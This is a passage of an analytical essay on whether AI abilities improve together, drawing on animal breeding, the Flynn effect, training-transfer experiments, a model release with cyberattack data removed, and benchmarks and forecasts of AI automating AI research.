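Here β lists the selection pressure on each trait, meaning how strongly the trait affects an animal's chance of becoming a parent when its other traits stay the same. V is a matrix, or table, of the traits' genetic variances and covariances. Suppose G and H are two traits with variances of 1 and a covariance of 0.8. The equation then becomes

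change in G = β(G) + 0.8 × β(H)

change in H = 0.8 × β(G) + β(H)

A pressure of 1 on G alone raises G by 1 and H by 0.8. Breeders call the change in H a correlated response. To prevent it, they can add a pressure of −0.8 on H, rejecting some animals because their H is too high. H then changes by 0.8 − 0.8, or 0. But G now rises by only 1 − 0.64, or 0.36, because many of the rejected animals also had high G. To get the full gain in G without changing H, breeders would need almost three times the pressure on both traits. With a covariance of 0.99, keeping H constant by the same method would eliminate 98% of the gain in G.

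AI developers do something similar when they train many variants of a model and build the next generation from the best ones. If V describes how the variants differ, selecting for programming skill also raises every ability that varies along with it.

V includes only the differences that offspring inherit. Suppose well-fed calves grow heavier and have glossier coats. Weight and gloss will correlate across farms, but if no genes affect both, breeding from the heaviest animals won't make the next generation's coats glossier. Like the feed, the budget in the earlier example can make programming and science correlate across companies even if the two aren't connected in the model that engineers copy and modify.

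Selection can also separate two traits that have a strong genetic correlation. In an experiment published in Nature in 2002, Patrícia Beldade and colleagues studied a butterfly with two eyespots on its forewing, whose sizes are positively correlated. In some lines, they selected for one large eyespot and one small one. After 25 generations, they had produced butterflies with only the first eyespot large and others with only the second large.

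Selection also changes V. If developers keep the half of their systems with the highest G, the variance of G among those systems falls from 1 to 0.36, the covariance falls from 0.8 to 0.29, and the correlation falls to 0.63. The same pressure on G then moves both capacities much less than before. Over many rounds, the changes that help both capacities may run out first, leaving mostly those that help one at the expense of the other. Mutation in animals and new designs in AI supply new variation, but this need not restore the old correlation. Chalmers's argument may need dozens of generations, and correlations measured in the first generation may become useless well before the process ends.

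### The Flynn effect

Average scores on IQ tests rose through most of the twentieth century in nearly every country that kept records, a trend called the Flynn effect after the political scientist James Flynn. In *One Century of Global IQ Gains* (2015), Jakob Pietschnig and Martin Voracek combined data on almost four million people from 31 countries and found an average rise of 0.28 IQ points a year. We can use this rise to test the single-scale view, even though nobody was trying to raise IQ scores. If people had simply gained more g, scores should have risen on all the tests, with the largest gains on those that correlate best with g.

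Flynn reported in *What Is Intelligence?* (2007) that between 1947 and 2002, American children gained about 24 points on a test that asks how two things are alike, but only about 4 on vocabulary. Among children of the same age, scores on these tests correlate at roughly 0.7, so a child who is 24 points above average on the first should be about 17 above average on the second. The correlation correctly describes the differences between children of the same age, but it would have poorly predicted how average scores changed over time.

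In *Is the Flynn effect on g?* (2013), Jan te Nijenhuis and Henk van der Flier compared how much scores on each test had risen with how strongly the test correlates with g. Across studies with more than 16,000 people, they found a modest negative correlation (−0.38), meaning that scores tended to rise slightly less on the tests that best reflect g. In 2004, Jelte Wicherts and colleagues applied a stricter method to five sets of older and newer results, and also found that a rise in the underlying factors could not explain the pattern of gains.

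Pietschnig and Voracek's data complicate this conclusion. Scores on tests of fluid reasoning, which are usually among the best measures of g, rose the most, by 0.41 points a year against 0.21 for crystallised knowledge. Some of this gain may reflect familiarity with abstract puzzles rather than better reasoning. But on either reading, some abilities improved much more than others over the twentieth century, and the abilities still correlated with one another.

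### Training people

Experiments on practice are closer to the case of the designer who raises G alone. In 1980, Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon described a student who practised repeating strings of digits for more than 230 hours. He went from repeating at most 7 digits to repeating 79. People's scores on this task correlate positively with their scores on nearly all other mental tests, yet his limit for letters was still about six. He was a keen runner and had learned to remember groups of digits as race times. This method didn't help with letters, so in the terms used earlier, he had improved e.

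A larger trial, ACTIVE, had the same result in older adults. Karlene Ball and colleagues (2002) assigned 2,832 people aged 65 to 94 to training in memory, reasoning or the speed of visual processing, or to no training. Each kind of training improved the ability it targeted but not the other two.

Training working memory seemed the most likely way to bring wider benefits, because so many tasks depend on it. Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme (2016) reviewed 145 comparisons between people who had trained their working memory and people who had not. Training improved performance on other memory tasks, an effect psychologists call near transfer. When the control group also did some kind of activity, they found no convincing evidence of far transfer, which is improvement in abilities such as reasoning, reading or arithmetic. Giovanni Sala and colleagues (2019) combined existing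 meta-analyses, covering music, chess and video games as well as working memory. After they corrected for placebo effects and for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the average far transfer was zero.

These results are evidence against any theory on which practice at one demanding task improves a general ability. They are weaker evidence against mutualism, the theory that abilities help each other grow. In the simulation by van der Maas and colleagues, when one ability improves, each of the others gains about a sixth as much. At that rate, training that raised working memory by half a standard deviation would raise reasoning by only 0.08 standard deviations, which most experiments are too small to detect.

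School raises IQ scores. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob (2018) estimated from 42 data sets, covering more than 600,000 people, that each extra year of school adds between 1 and 5 points. But school teaches many things at once. In 2015, Ritchie and other colleagues had studied 1,091 Scots who took tests at ages 11 and 70, and found that education was better described as improving particular skills than as improving g. So teaching people many things seems to be the most reliable way to make them better at many tasks.

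### Training models on one subject

The human brain may be a poor guide to how AI improves, because practice changes the brain slowly and nobody can redesign the parts that abilities share. Training, by contrast, can change every parameter of an AI model. Researchers can also train copies of one model on different subjects and test each copy on every subject, which they can't do with people.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, used two methods to train a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems only. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate correct solutions, here written by a larger model. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own solutions, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

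| Test | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Tasks with little reasoning (average of four) | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

Both methods roughly doubled the mathematics score, but programming improved under one and got worse under the other. We could not have predicted from the size of the rise in G whether H would rise or fall. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed the model's internal representations and word choices much less than the other method did, which may explain why it did less damage to other abilities.

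Part of the difference may reflect the format of the answers more than ability. One of the tasks that require little reasoning asks whether a text contains made-up information. Guessing yes or no should get about half of the answers right, but the model scored 2.3% after imitation, which suggests that it had stopped answering in the expected format. Still, *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports a similar difference. Models that learned to find counterexamples in mathematics also improved on standard mathematics tests, and the improvement came from the reinforcement stage, not the earlier imitation stage.

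The amount of transfer also depends on the training subject. In *Transferability for General Reasoning*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train small models in six subjects. Training on questions about tables of data raised scores by 14.6 percentage points in "simulation", which includes predicting a program's output. The same amount of training on mathematics raised those scores by 5.0 points. Mathematics was among the least transferable subjects, although developers rely on it more than any other for this kind of training.

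Their explanation resembles the breeder's equation. Training on a subject moves the parameters a small distance in the direction that most reduces errors there, called the gradient. If g₁ and g₂ are the gradients for two subjects and η is the size of the step, a step on the first subject reduces the error on the second by approximately

η × (g₁ · g₂)

The dot product g₁ · g₂ multiplies the matching entries of the two lists and adds the results. For a model with two parameters, gradients of (3, 4) and (4, 3) give 12 + 12 = 24, so training on one subject helps the other. Gradients of (3, 4) and (4, −3) give 12 − 12 = 0, so training on one has no effect on the other. A negative result would mean that training on one harms the other. In V, the covariance plays the same role. Yang and colleagues found that the gradients for mathematics and programming pointed in nearly unrelated directions, and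 sometimes in slightly opposed ones. They suspect that the models had already seen so much of both subjects that more training only improved skills specific to each.

The equation is symmetric, since g₁ · g₂ equals g₂ · g₁, and so is V, but transfer over a full course of training is not. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning in any of four areas improved a small model's mathematics, while its performance on logic and puzzles improved mainly with training on logic and puzzles. Mathematics seems to benefit a lot from training in other areas, while training in mathematics does little for them. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found that training on ordinary chat requests improved mathematics and programming almost as much as training on mathematics did.

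Training on chat requests probably teaches a model little mathematics and instead makes it better at using knowledge it already has. If so, such training could quickly improve many abilities, but the improvement would be weak evidence for an intelligence explosion, because this kind of gain can happen only once.

Models acquire most of that knowledge in pretraining, when they learn to predict enormous amounts of text. In *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested the common belief that code in this text improves reasoning in general. They pretrained models on a collection of about 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), then repeated this without the pure code and again without the mathematics. Each time, they added more of everything else to keep the total the same.

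Including code in the training data improved programming but lowered scores on mathematics tests by 14.38% on average. Scores on simple school problems barely changed, while scores on olympiad problems fell by 47%. Including mathematics raised scores by 37.11% on a competitive programming test but lowered them by 17.30% on a test of predicting what programs do, even though a benchmark index might count both tests as coding.

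Earlier studies found that training on code improves reasoning. Zhao and colleagues think this is partly because the code data in those studies included web pages that mix code with explanations. They kept such pages in every version of their own training data. When they replaced part of the mathematics data with more carefully structured worked solutions, mathematics scores rose by 17.56% on average, while programming scores fell by only about 1%.

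The losses in this experiment occur because the amount of training data is fixed, so every page of code replaces a page of something else. A company that doubles its training data can add code without removing any mathematics, and both abilities may improve. This has usually happened from one generation of models to the next, which helps explain why programming and mathematics can correlate strongly across models even though, within a single model's training data, more of one leaves less room for the other.

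Developers who want H can train for it directly instead of relying on gains in G to improve it. This is roughly Chalmers's route through H′, the capacity to create systems with H. But the reinforcement learning in most of these experiments requires a way to check answers, so gains from G matter most for the abilities that nobody knows how to check.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Sometimes developers want to improve one ability without improving another. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model strong at programming whose weights anyone would be able to download. To limit misuse, Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports results from the company's own test of how well models exploit real software flaws. The previous model, K3, solved 33.3%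 of the tasks. A version of K3.1 Pro trained with that material included solved 90.5%, and the released version solved 81%.

Leaving out the material therefore reduced a 57.2-point gain by 9.5 points, so 83% of the gain remained. Because scores can't exceed 100%, one might prefer to compare odds. K3 solved 0.5 tasks for every one it failed, the released model 4.3, and the uncut version 9.5. On a logarithmic scale of odds, 73% of the gain remained. The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but on either scale, most of the improvement in hacking didn't depend on the material that Moonshot removed.

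The gain in hacking may be a correlated response to better programming, since finding and exploiting a flaw involves reading and writing a lot of code. But according to Moonshot's announcement on the Kimi blog, the company used far more computing power on reinforcement learning across hundreds of areas at once, and K3.1 Pro improved in all of them. The gain could therefore have come from any of these areas, from a combination of them, or from relevant material that the filter missed.

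The older model, K3, suggests that hacking ability does not always follow general ability. K3 did well on general benchmarks, but in a British and American government evaluation published by NIST, the US standards agency, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network. The most capable American models completed 28.5. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers a possible explanation. A US official had accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of one of Anthropic's models. If so, those outputs would have taught K3 a lot about programming but very little about attacks, because Anthropic blocks requests for advanced hacking.

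If the accusation is true, K3 learned by imitation and acquired the abilities its examples covered, while K3.1 Pro learned by reinforcement and got better at hacking with few examples of it. This would fit the results of Huan and colleagues, but the accusation is unproven, and comparing these two models is not a controlled experiment.

In terms of the breeder's equation, removing the material reduces the direct pressure on hacking towards zero, but hacking ability still rises as a correlated response to the pressure on programming. To hold hacking ability at K3's level, Moonshot would probably have had to train against it, which might also have reduced the improvement in programming.

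## Whether AI research takes one ability or several

In Chalmers's argument, the ability to build better AI is a single capacity, G. In practice, AI research takes several abilities. Researchers choose problems, design experiments, write code, judge results and occasionally have a new idea, which takes a lot of computing power to test. AI systems are much better at some of these tasks than others, so whether G keeps rising depends partly on whether strength in one can make up for weakness in another.

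### The parts of AI research

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) divides AI research into two broad abilities. Implementation covers writing code, fixing it and running experiments. Research taste covers deciding which problems are worth solving, which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. *TastyBench* (Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) divides research taste further into the "strategic" choice of which goal to pursue and the "tactical" choice of how to pursue it.

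Computing power is a separate input. AI companies need it to train the models they release, run the AI systems that help with research, and carry out experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research computing power for experiments and 10% for final training runs.

These inputs can partly replace each other. A researcher with good taste chooses more informative experiments and so needs less computing power to make the same progress. When each experiment takes little computing power, a researcher with poor taste can sometimes get by with trying everything.

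### When one part holds up the rest

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI learns to do 90 days' worth of the work 100 times faster. Those 90 days shrink to 0.9, but the other 10 remain, so the project takes 10.9 days and goes about 9 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would go only 10 times faster, as in Thorstad's example of an algorithm with one slow part.

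This calculation assumes that extra fast work can't replace any of the slow work. Economists have a more general formula that allows for any degree of replacement. For two inputs, it is

R = [αL^ρ + (1 − α)E^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where R is research output, L is the labour of people and AI systems, E is computing power for experiments, and α is the weight of labour. The number ρ determines the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If computing becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, a company that minimises its costs will use about σ% more computing relative to labour. When σ is 0, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels. When σ is very large, either input can stand in for the other. As σ approaches 1, the formula becomes R = L^α × E^(1 − α).

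The table shows what happens if labour has a weight of 0.9 and computing power stays fixed. Research output starts at 1.

| σ | Output with 100 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 1/2 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 4/5 | 46 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 63 | No limit |
| 2 | 83 | No limit |

The 100-day project matches the row for 1/2, because there ρ is −1 and the formula adds up the time that each part takes. Whenever σ is below 1, output has a ceiling, but it can be very high. If σ is 4/5, computing power would eventually hold research back, but only after an enormous rise in output.

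Cunningham and colleagues apply similar arithmetic to the algorithms themselves. Suppose that training a model consists of two processes that use equal computing power, and AI can help researchers improve only one of them. If that process becomes 100 times as efficient, training becomes almost twice as efficient, and improving the process further adds almost nothing. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall, a pattern the paper calls a growth spurt. Some processes also have little room for improvement. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can get only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, as in making a finished model run faster, and less where it takes many, as in designing a new kind of model.

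### Is computing power the bottleneck?

In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ from data on four leading AI companies. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, so changes in how the companies combined computing and labour should show how easily one can replace the other. Whitfill and Wu found that the two are good substitutes in one version of their analysis, but not in another, which accounted for the possibility that experiments may have to grow as the best models grow. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive.

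Newer evidence comes from METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, which examined how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. According to a summary by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research work had probably caused most of the acceleration. METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But outsiders can't check the most important part of the case, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses the redactions, adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

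Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that the doubling rules out the strongest kind of bottleneck. Labour had grown faster than before, and progress sped up even though computing power had not grown any faster. Davidson adds that computing power could become a bottleneck later, which always seemed more plausible. Some algorithms may also work only in very large models, so researchers who can't train larger models might never find them.

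The formula supports this caution. With the weights in the table, doubling research output takes 2.25 times the labour if σ is 1/2, 2.16 times if σ is 1, and 2.13 times if σ is 2. Nobody can measure AI's contribution to research precisely enough to distinguish these figures. But if σ is 1/2, more labour can never make research more than 10 times faster, while if σ is 1 or 2 there is no limit.

### Work that a computer can score

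AI's progress is clearest in programming tasks with checkable answers. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that METR's time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled humans who tried them.

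The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. The forum user ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual testers would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3, turning 27 hours into 62 or 12. METR may also have had stronger testers on the harder tasks, which could bias the doubling time itself. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

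The tasks are also tidier than most research. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that each task is self-contained and clearly specified, whereas most real work depends on earlier conversations and familiarity with a project. A two-hour task is one that a new employee could finish in two hours, though someone who knew the project well might need much less time.

The writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's measure with data on AI's performance in real work at OpenAI and Google. For tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, the METR-style estimates of task length were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. If the length of real-work tasks that models can complete also doubled every 3.6 months, a factor of 33 would mean a delay of about 18 months, but Naam finds that the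 gap is growing. If so, skill at well-specified tasks carries over only partly to messier work, even though both are "programming".

*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), another METR experiment, measured how much a better model helps people. Participants had eight hours to make a script for training a model run faster, using either Anthropic's older Opus 4.6 or its newer Fable 5, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The experiment was a pilot that covered a single task and measured only speed. A faster script saves computing power for later research, but the experiment did not test whether that leads to a better model, or how much more a better model would help.

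### Choosing experiments

A model that programs well could get good research results even if it chose its experiments badly, because it would carry them out quickly and without mistakes. Jaffe and Sherburn designed TasteVal to measure the choice of experiments separately from the ability to carry them out. It splits the work between a Researcher and a Coder. The Researcher, who is either a person or the model under test, decides which experiments to run and describes them in words. The Coder writes the programs, runs them on a single chip and reports the results. The Coder is always the same model, Anthropic's Opus 4.8, and isn't told whether the Researcher is a person or a machine. Other AI systems read the messages between the two, to stop the Coder from making research decisions or the Researcher from writing code.

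The eight tasks include selecting data for pretraining and making a model resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each expert to read up on the relevant field first. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard. Every Researcher could use up to 40 hours of chip time.

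The main measure is how much chip time a Researcher needs. If the expert needs 40 hours of chip time to reach a score that a model reaches with 20, the model's "compute multiplier" is 2. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 had the highest average, at 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, had 0.03. The multiplier of the best models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months after that.

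Their final results improved much more slowly. Jaffe and Sherburn also scored each Researcher's best solution after the full 40 hours, on a scale where a naive solution gets 0 and the expert's gets 1. These scores doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no sign of acceleration. Recent models have therefore become much quicker at reaching a good solution, but the quality of their final solutions has not accelerated in the same way. The two trends aren't strictly comparable, because the quality scale has no natural unit like an hour of chip time.

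Models usually write and run their own code, so Jaffe and Sherburn tested whether the split handicaps them by letting Opus 4.8 play both roles. Its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 with a separate Coder, a difference well within the margin of error.

The results also suggest that thinking can replace some of the computing power used for experiments. The multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, rose as it did more reasoning. In the most demanding setting, it had to keep thinking between experiments, and it often predicted a result and decided what would make it stop. Its estimated multiplier there was 1.38 times as high as in the ordinary setting with maximum reasoning, but the interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no improvement. Models have also become better at predicting the scores of experiments. The best have closed about half the gap between repeating the last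 score and the most accurate prediction that random variation allows.

Taste for experiments has improved along with general capability throughout, as a single scale would suggest, but not at a constant rate. Before December 2025, the multiplier doubled for every 15.7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number. Since then, it has doubled for every 4.6 points. Predictions of taste based on the earlier relation would soon have been far too low.

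### Judging results and finding new ideas

A researcher can design experiments well and still judge their results badly. The strongest human Researchers in TasteVal first repeated the same experiment to measure how much its result varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment. It also tended to test several changes at once, while people usually tested one at a time.

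Models do worse on tasks where nobody can calculate a score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, so this weakness may not last.

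*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models judge research before it begins. Models saw 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and were asked which one in each pair was better. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that another expert would agree 77% of the time.

But the researchers themselves found the comparisons hard. Their first opinions predicted other experts' preferences only 53% of the time, and agreement improved only after they discussed the proposals and discarded the judgements they felt unsure about. The test measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which project would succeed. It is therefore stronger evidence that models lack the taste these researchers share than that models would choose worse projects.

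To look for new ideas, Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI system sort 540 of the models' final solutions by originality. "Tuned" solutions adjusted an existing recipe, "composed" ones combined known methods, "modified" ones changed the structure of a known method, and "invented" ones had a part that did not exist in the literature. None of the solutions counted as invented, and neither did any of about 1,600 further experiments, including failed ones, from the most successful runs.

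This could mean that AI research will slow down once the known methods run out. But the human experts invented nothing either. Of their solutions, 20% were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. TasteVal shows that models can surpass experts at this kind of research without inventing anything. It can't show whether models are worse than people at invention, because problems that an expert can make good progress on in 40 hours of chip time may not require it.

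### Pretraining loss

All the parts of AI research might improve together if the models improve at something more basic. The best candidate is predicting text, which models learn to do in pretraining. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of p, its loss on that token is −ln p, which is 0.69 when p is 1/2 and 0 when p is 1. The average loss over a text is called log-perplexity.

In November 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which gives the log-perplexity of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code held out of the training data. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gives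 to the correct token used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17%.

This is surprising because earlier research found that each tenfold increase in computing power reduces the loss by less than the one before. If companies had only kept adding computing power at the usual rate, progress should have slowed.

A lower loss could raise many abilities at once, like the shared part in the previous section's first example. A model has to represent what a program does in order to predict its next line, and the same knowledge is useful for writing programs, finding errors and guessing how an experiment will turn out. But OpenAI measured the loss only on code. A company can reduce that loss by training on more code, which made models worse at mathematics in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. Measuring the loss on scientific papers or legal arguments would be a better test of whether improving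 one ability also improves the others.

The 13 figures also don't show why the loss fell faster. AI may have found better training methods, people may have found them, or OpenAI may have used much more computing power. Only the first would be evidence that AI progress speeds up further AI progress. OpenAI's post does suggest that AI could bring many pretraining advances in quick succession as early as 2027. That is easier to imagine for pretraining than for most research, because researchers can score every proposed change by its effect on the loss.

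### Does the loop sustain itself?

If AI doubled the speed of research once and its contribution then stayed the same, progress would be twice as fast but would not keep accelerating. Time horizons, the experiment with Fable 5 and the faster fall in loss show that models are improving quickly or saving people time. Evidence of self-amplification has to show how much better each new model is than the last at producing its successor.

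Cunningham and colleagues calculate how much better it would have to be for progress to accelerate with the number of researchers and the amount of computing power fixed. They estimate that gaining one ECI point takes algorithms that are about 15% more efficient. In the past, efficiency has improved at a steady rate only when research effort grew just as fast, because new improvements get harder to find. So by the time a model is one point better, research effort has to be about 15% higher, or the next point will take longer than the last. Without more people or chips, the extra effort has to come from the better model.

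Cunningham and colleagues used engineers' own reports of how much AI helps them to estimate that a one-point gain raises research productivity by only about 9%. By this estimate, AI was speeding up progress but could not sustain the acceleration by itself. They call the calculation very rough and say the effect has recently been getting stronger.

A figure below 15% would cast doubt on the claim that superintelligence would follow within decades or years, but it would not refute Chalmers's first premise. His argument sets no time limit, so each system could still build one that was 10% better, though each generation would take longer than the one before.

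TasteVal may change the estimate, because better taste also gets more out of the computing power used for experiments. If the multiplier doubles every 4.6 points, one point makes experiments 15.1% more productive. Estimates for AI labour range from 15% to 30% per point, so suppose the figure is 25%. Cunningham and colleagues weight each input by its share of research spending. If a company splits its research budget equally between experiments and AI labour, a one-point gain raises its productivity by about 20%, which is more than enough. If it splits the budget equally among experiments, AI labour and human researchers, whom a better model doesn't improve, the gain is about 13%, which is too little.

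So the loop might sustain itself only once AI does all or nearly all of the research. To reach this result, Jaffe and Sherburn assume that taste improves as fast in a leading company's enormous experiments as it does on a single chip. They call the result a naive extrapolation, not a forecast.

Davidson reads the METR assessment similarly. He thinks it greatly strengthens the case that AI will soon automate AI research, because AI is better at the work than he had realised and is improving faster, but only moderately strengthens the case that progress will then keep accelerating. Better models have clearly provided much more research labour, but it is less certain that labour alone can keep raising research output. Some of the recent acceleration may also have come from reinforcement learning, which made progress easier for everyone, rather than from AI's own work. Davidson concludes that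 it is still uncertain whether progress will keep accelerating.

### Is mathematics a good guide?

AI has recently progressed very quickly in mathematics, and forecasters disagree about what this implies for AI research. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used to think superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

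There is some support for inferring that an AI good at mathematics will also be good at AI research. Both fields have clear measures of success, such as a valid proof or a lower loss, and models can train on problems that have them. But a computer can check a formal proof with very little compute, while checking a new training method requires a training run, which is very expensive if the method works only in large models. AI could therefore generate ideas for pretraining as quickly as it generates proofs and still have to wait to find out which ones work.

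For AI to go from mastering AI research to mastering every field, gains in abilities that are easy to check must also improve its other abilities. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan doubt that they will in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research, but they don't assume that this will lead to superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. They also think that people and organisations will determine the pace of AI's effects more than its capabilities will.

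Cunningham and colleagues present a model in which both sides could be partly right. They separate "narrow" capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. These are close to Chalmers's G and H. Only the narrow capabilities need to rise for the loop to sustain itself. Suppose better AI makes each doubling of algorithmic efficiency take half as long as the last, but each doubling also adds only half as much to broad capabilities. AI research would then keep accelerating while broad capabilities rose at a steady pace.

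One experiment in TasteVal bears directly on whether the gap is growing. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method for four of the tasks, so models had to work out for themselves how to measure progress.

| Model | Multiplier with the score visible | Multiplier with the score hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 |
| Opus 5.0 | 1.12 | 0.54 |

Both models lost more than half their multiplier when the score was hidden, though with only four tasks neither drop is statistically significant. The newer model kept 49% of its multiplier and the older one 40%, so the gap shrank slightly in proportion, even though the absolute difference between the columns is about seven times as large for the newer model. The hidden-score tasks are still far from open-ended, because a definite score existed and the models only had to guess at it. The results suggest that progress on checkable tasks carries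 over to slightly messier ones, but they don't show that it carries over to choosing a research direction or running a company.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI's abilities to rise together, and soon. All the forecasters in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow progress. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is their estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research. For AI to go from that speedup to virtually all tasks so quickly, the remaining parts of research can't lag far behind programming, and broad abilities can't lag far behind research.

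Part of this assumption is explicit in the group's published model, where research taste improves as AI becomes more capable overall. Jaffe and Sherburn put their own measurements into the model, with settings that one of the group's forecasters had chosen in August. The chance that better taste alone would make progress accelerate rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. But they had to assume that the kinds of taste they had not measured, such as choosing which problems to work on, improve as fast as choosing experiments. If problem choice improves more slowly, the 88% is too high and the 2028 date is too early.

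The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In a debate on Patel's podcast in late November, he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. He had argued in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025) that AI research depends on computing power and data as well as research effort, so more effort alone would not be enough for an explosion. On that view, σ is low, and a superb AI programmer would spend much of its time waiting for experiments.

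Erdil's forecast could hold even if AI kept improving at research, and a loop that never sustained itself could still have large effects. Davidson estimates that automating AI research would make progress two to three times as fast even if it accelerated no further, and he doubts that society could handle that pace.
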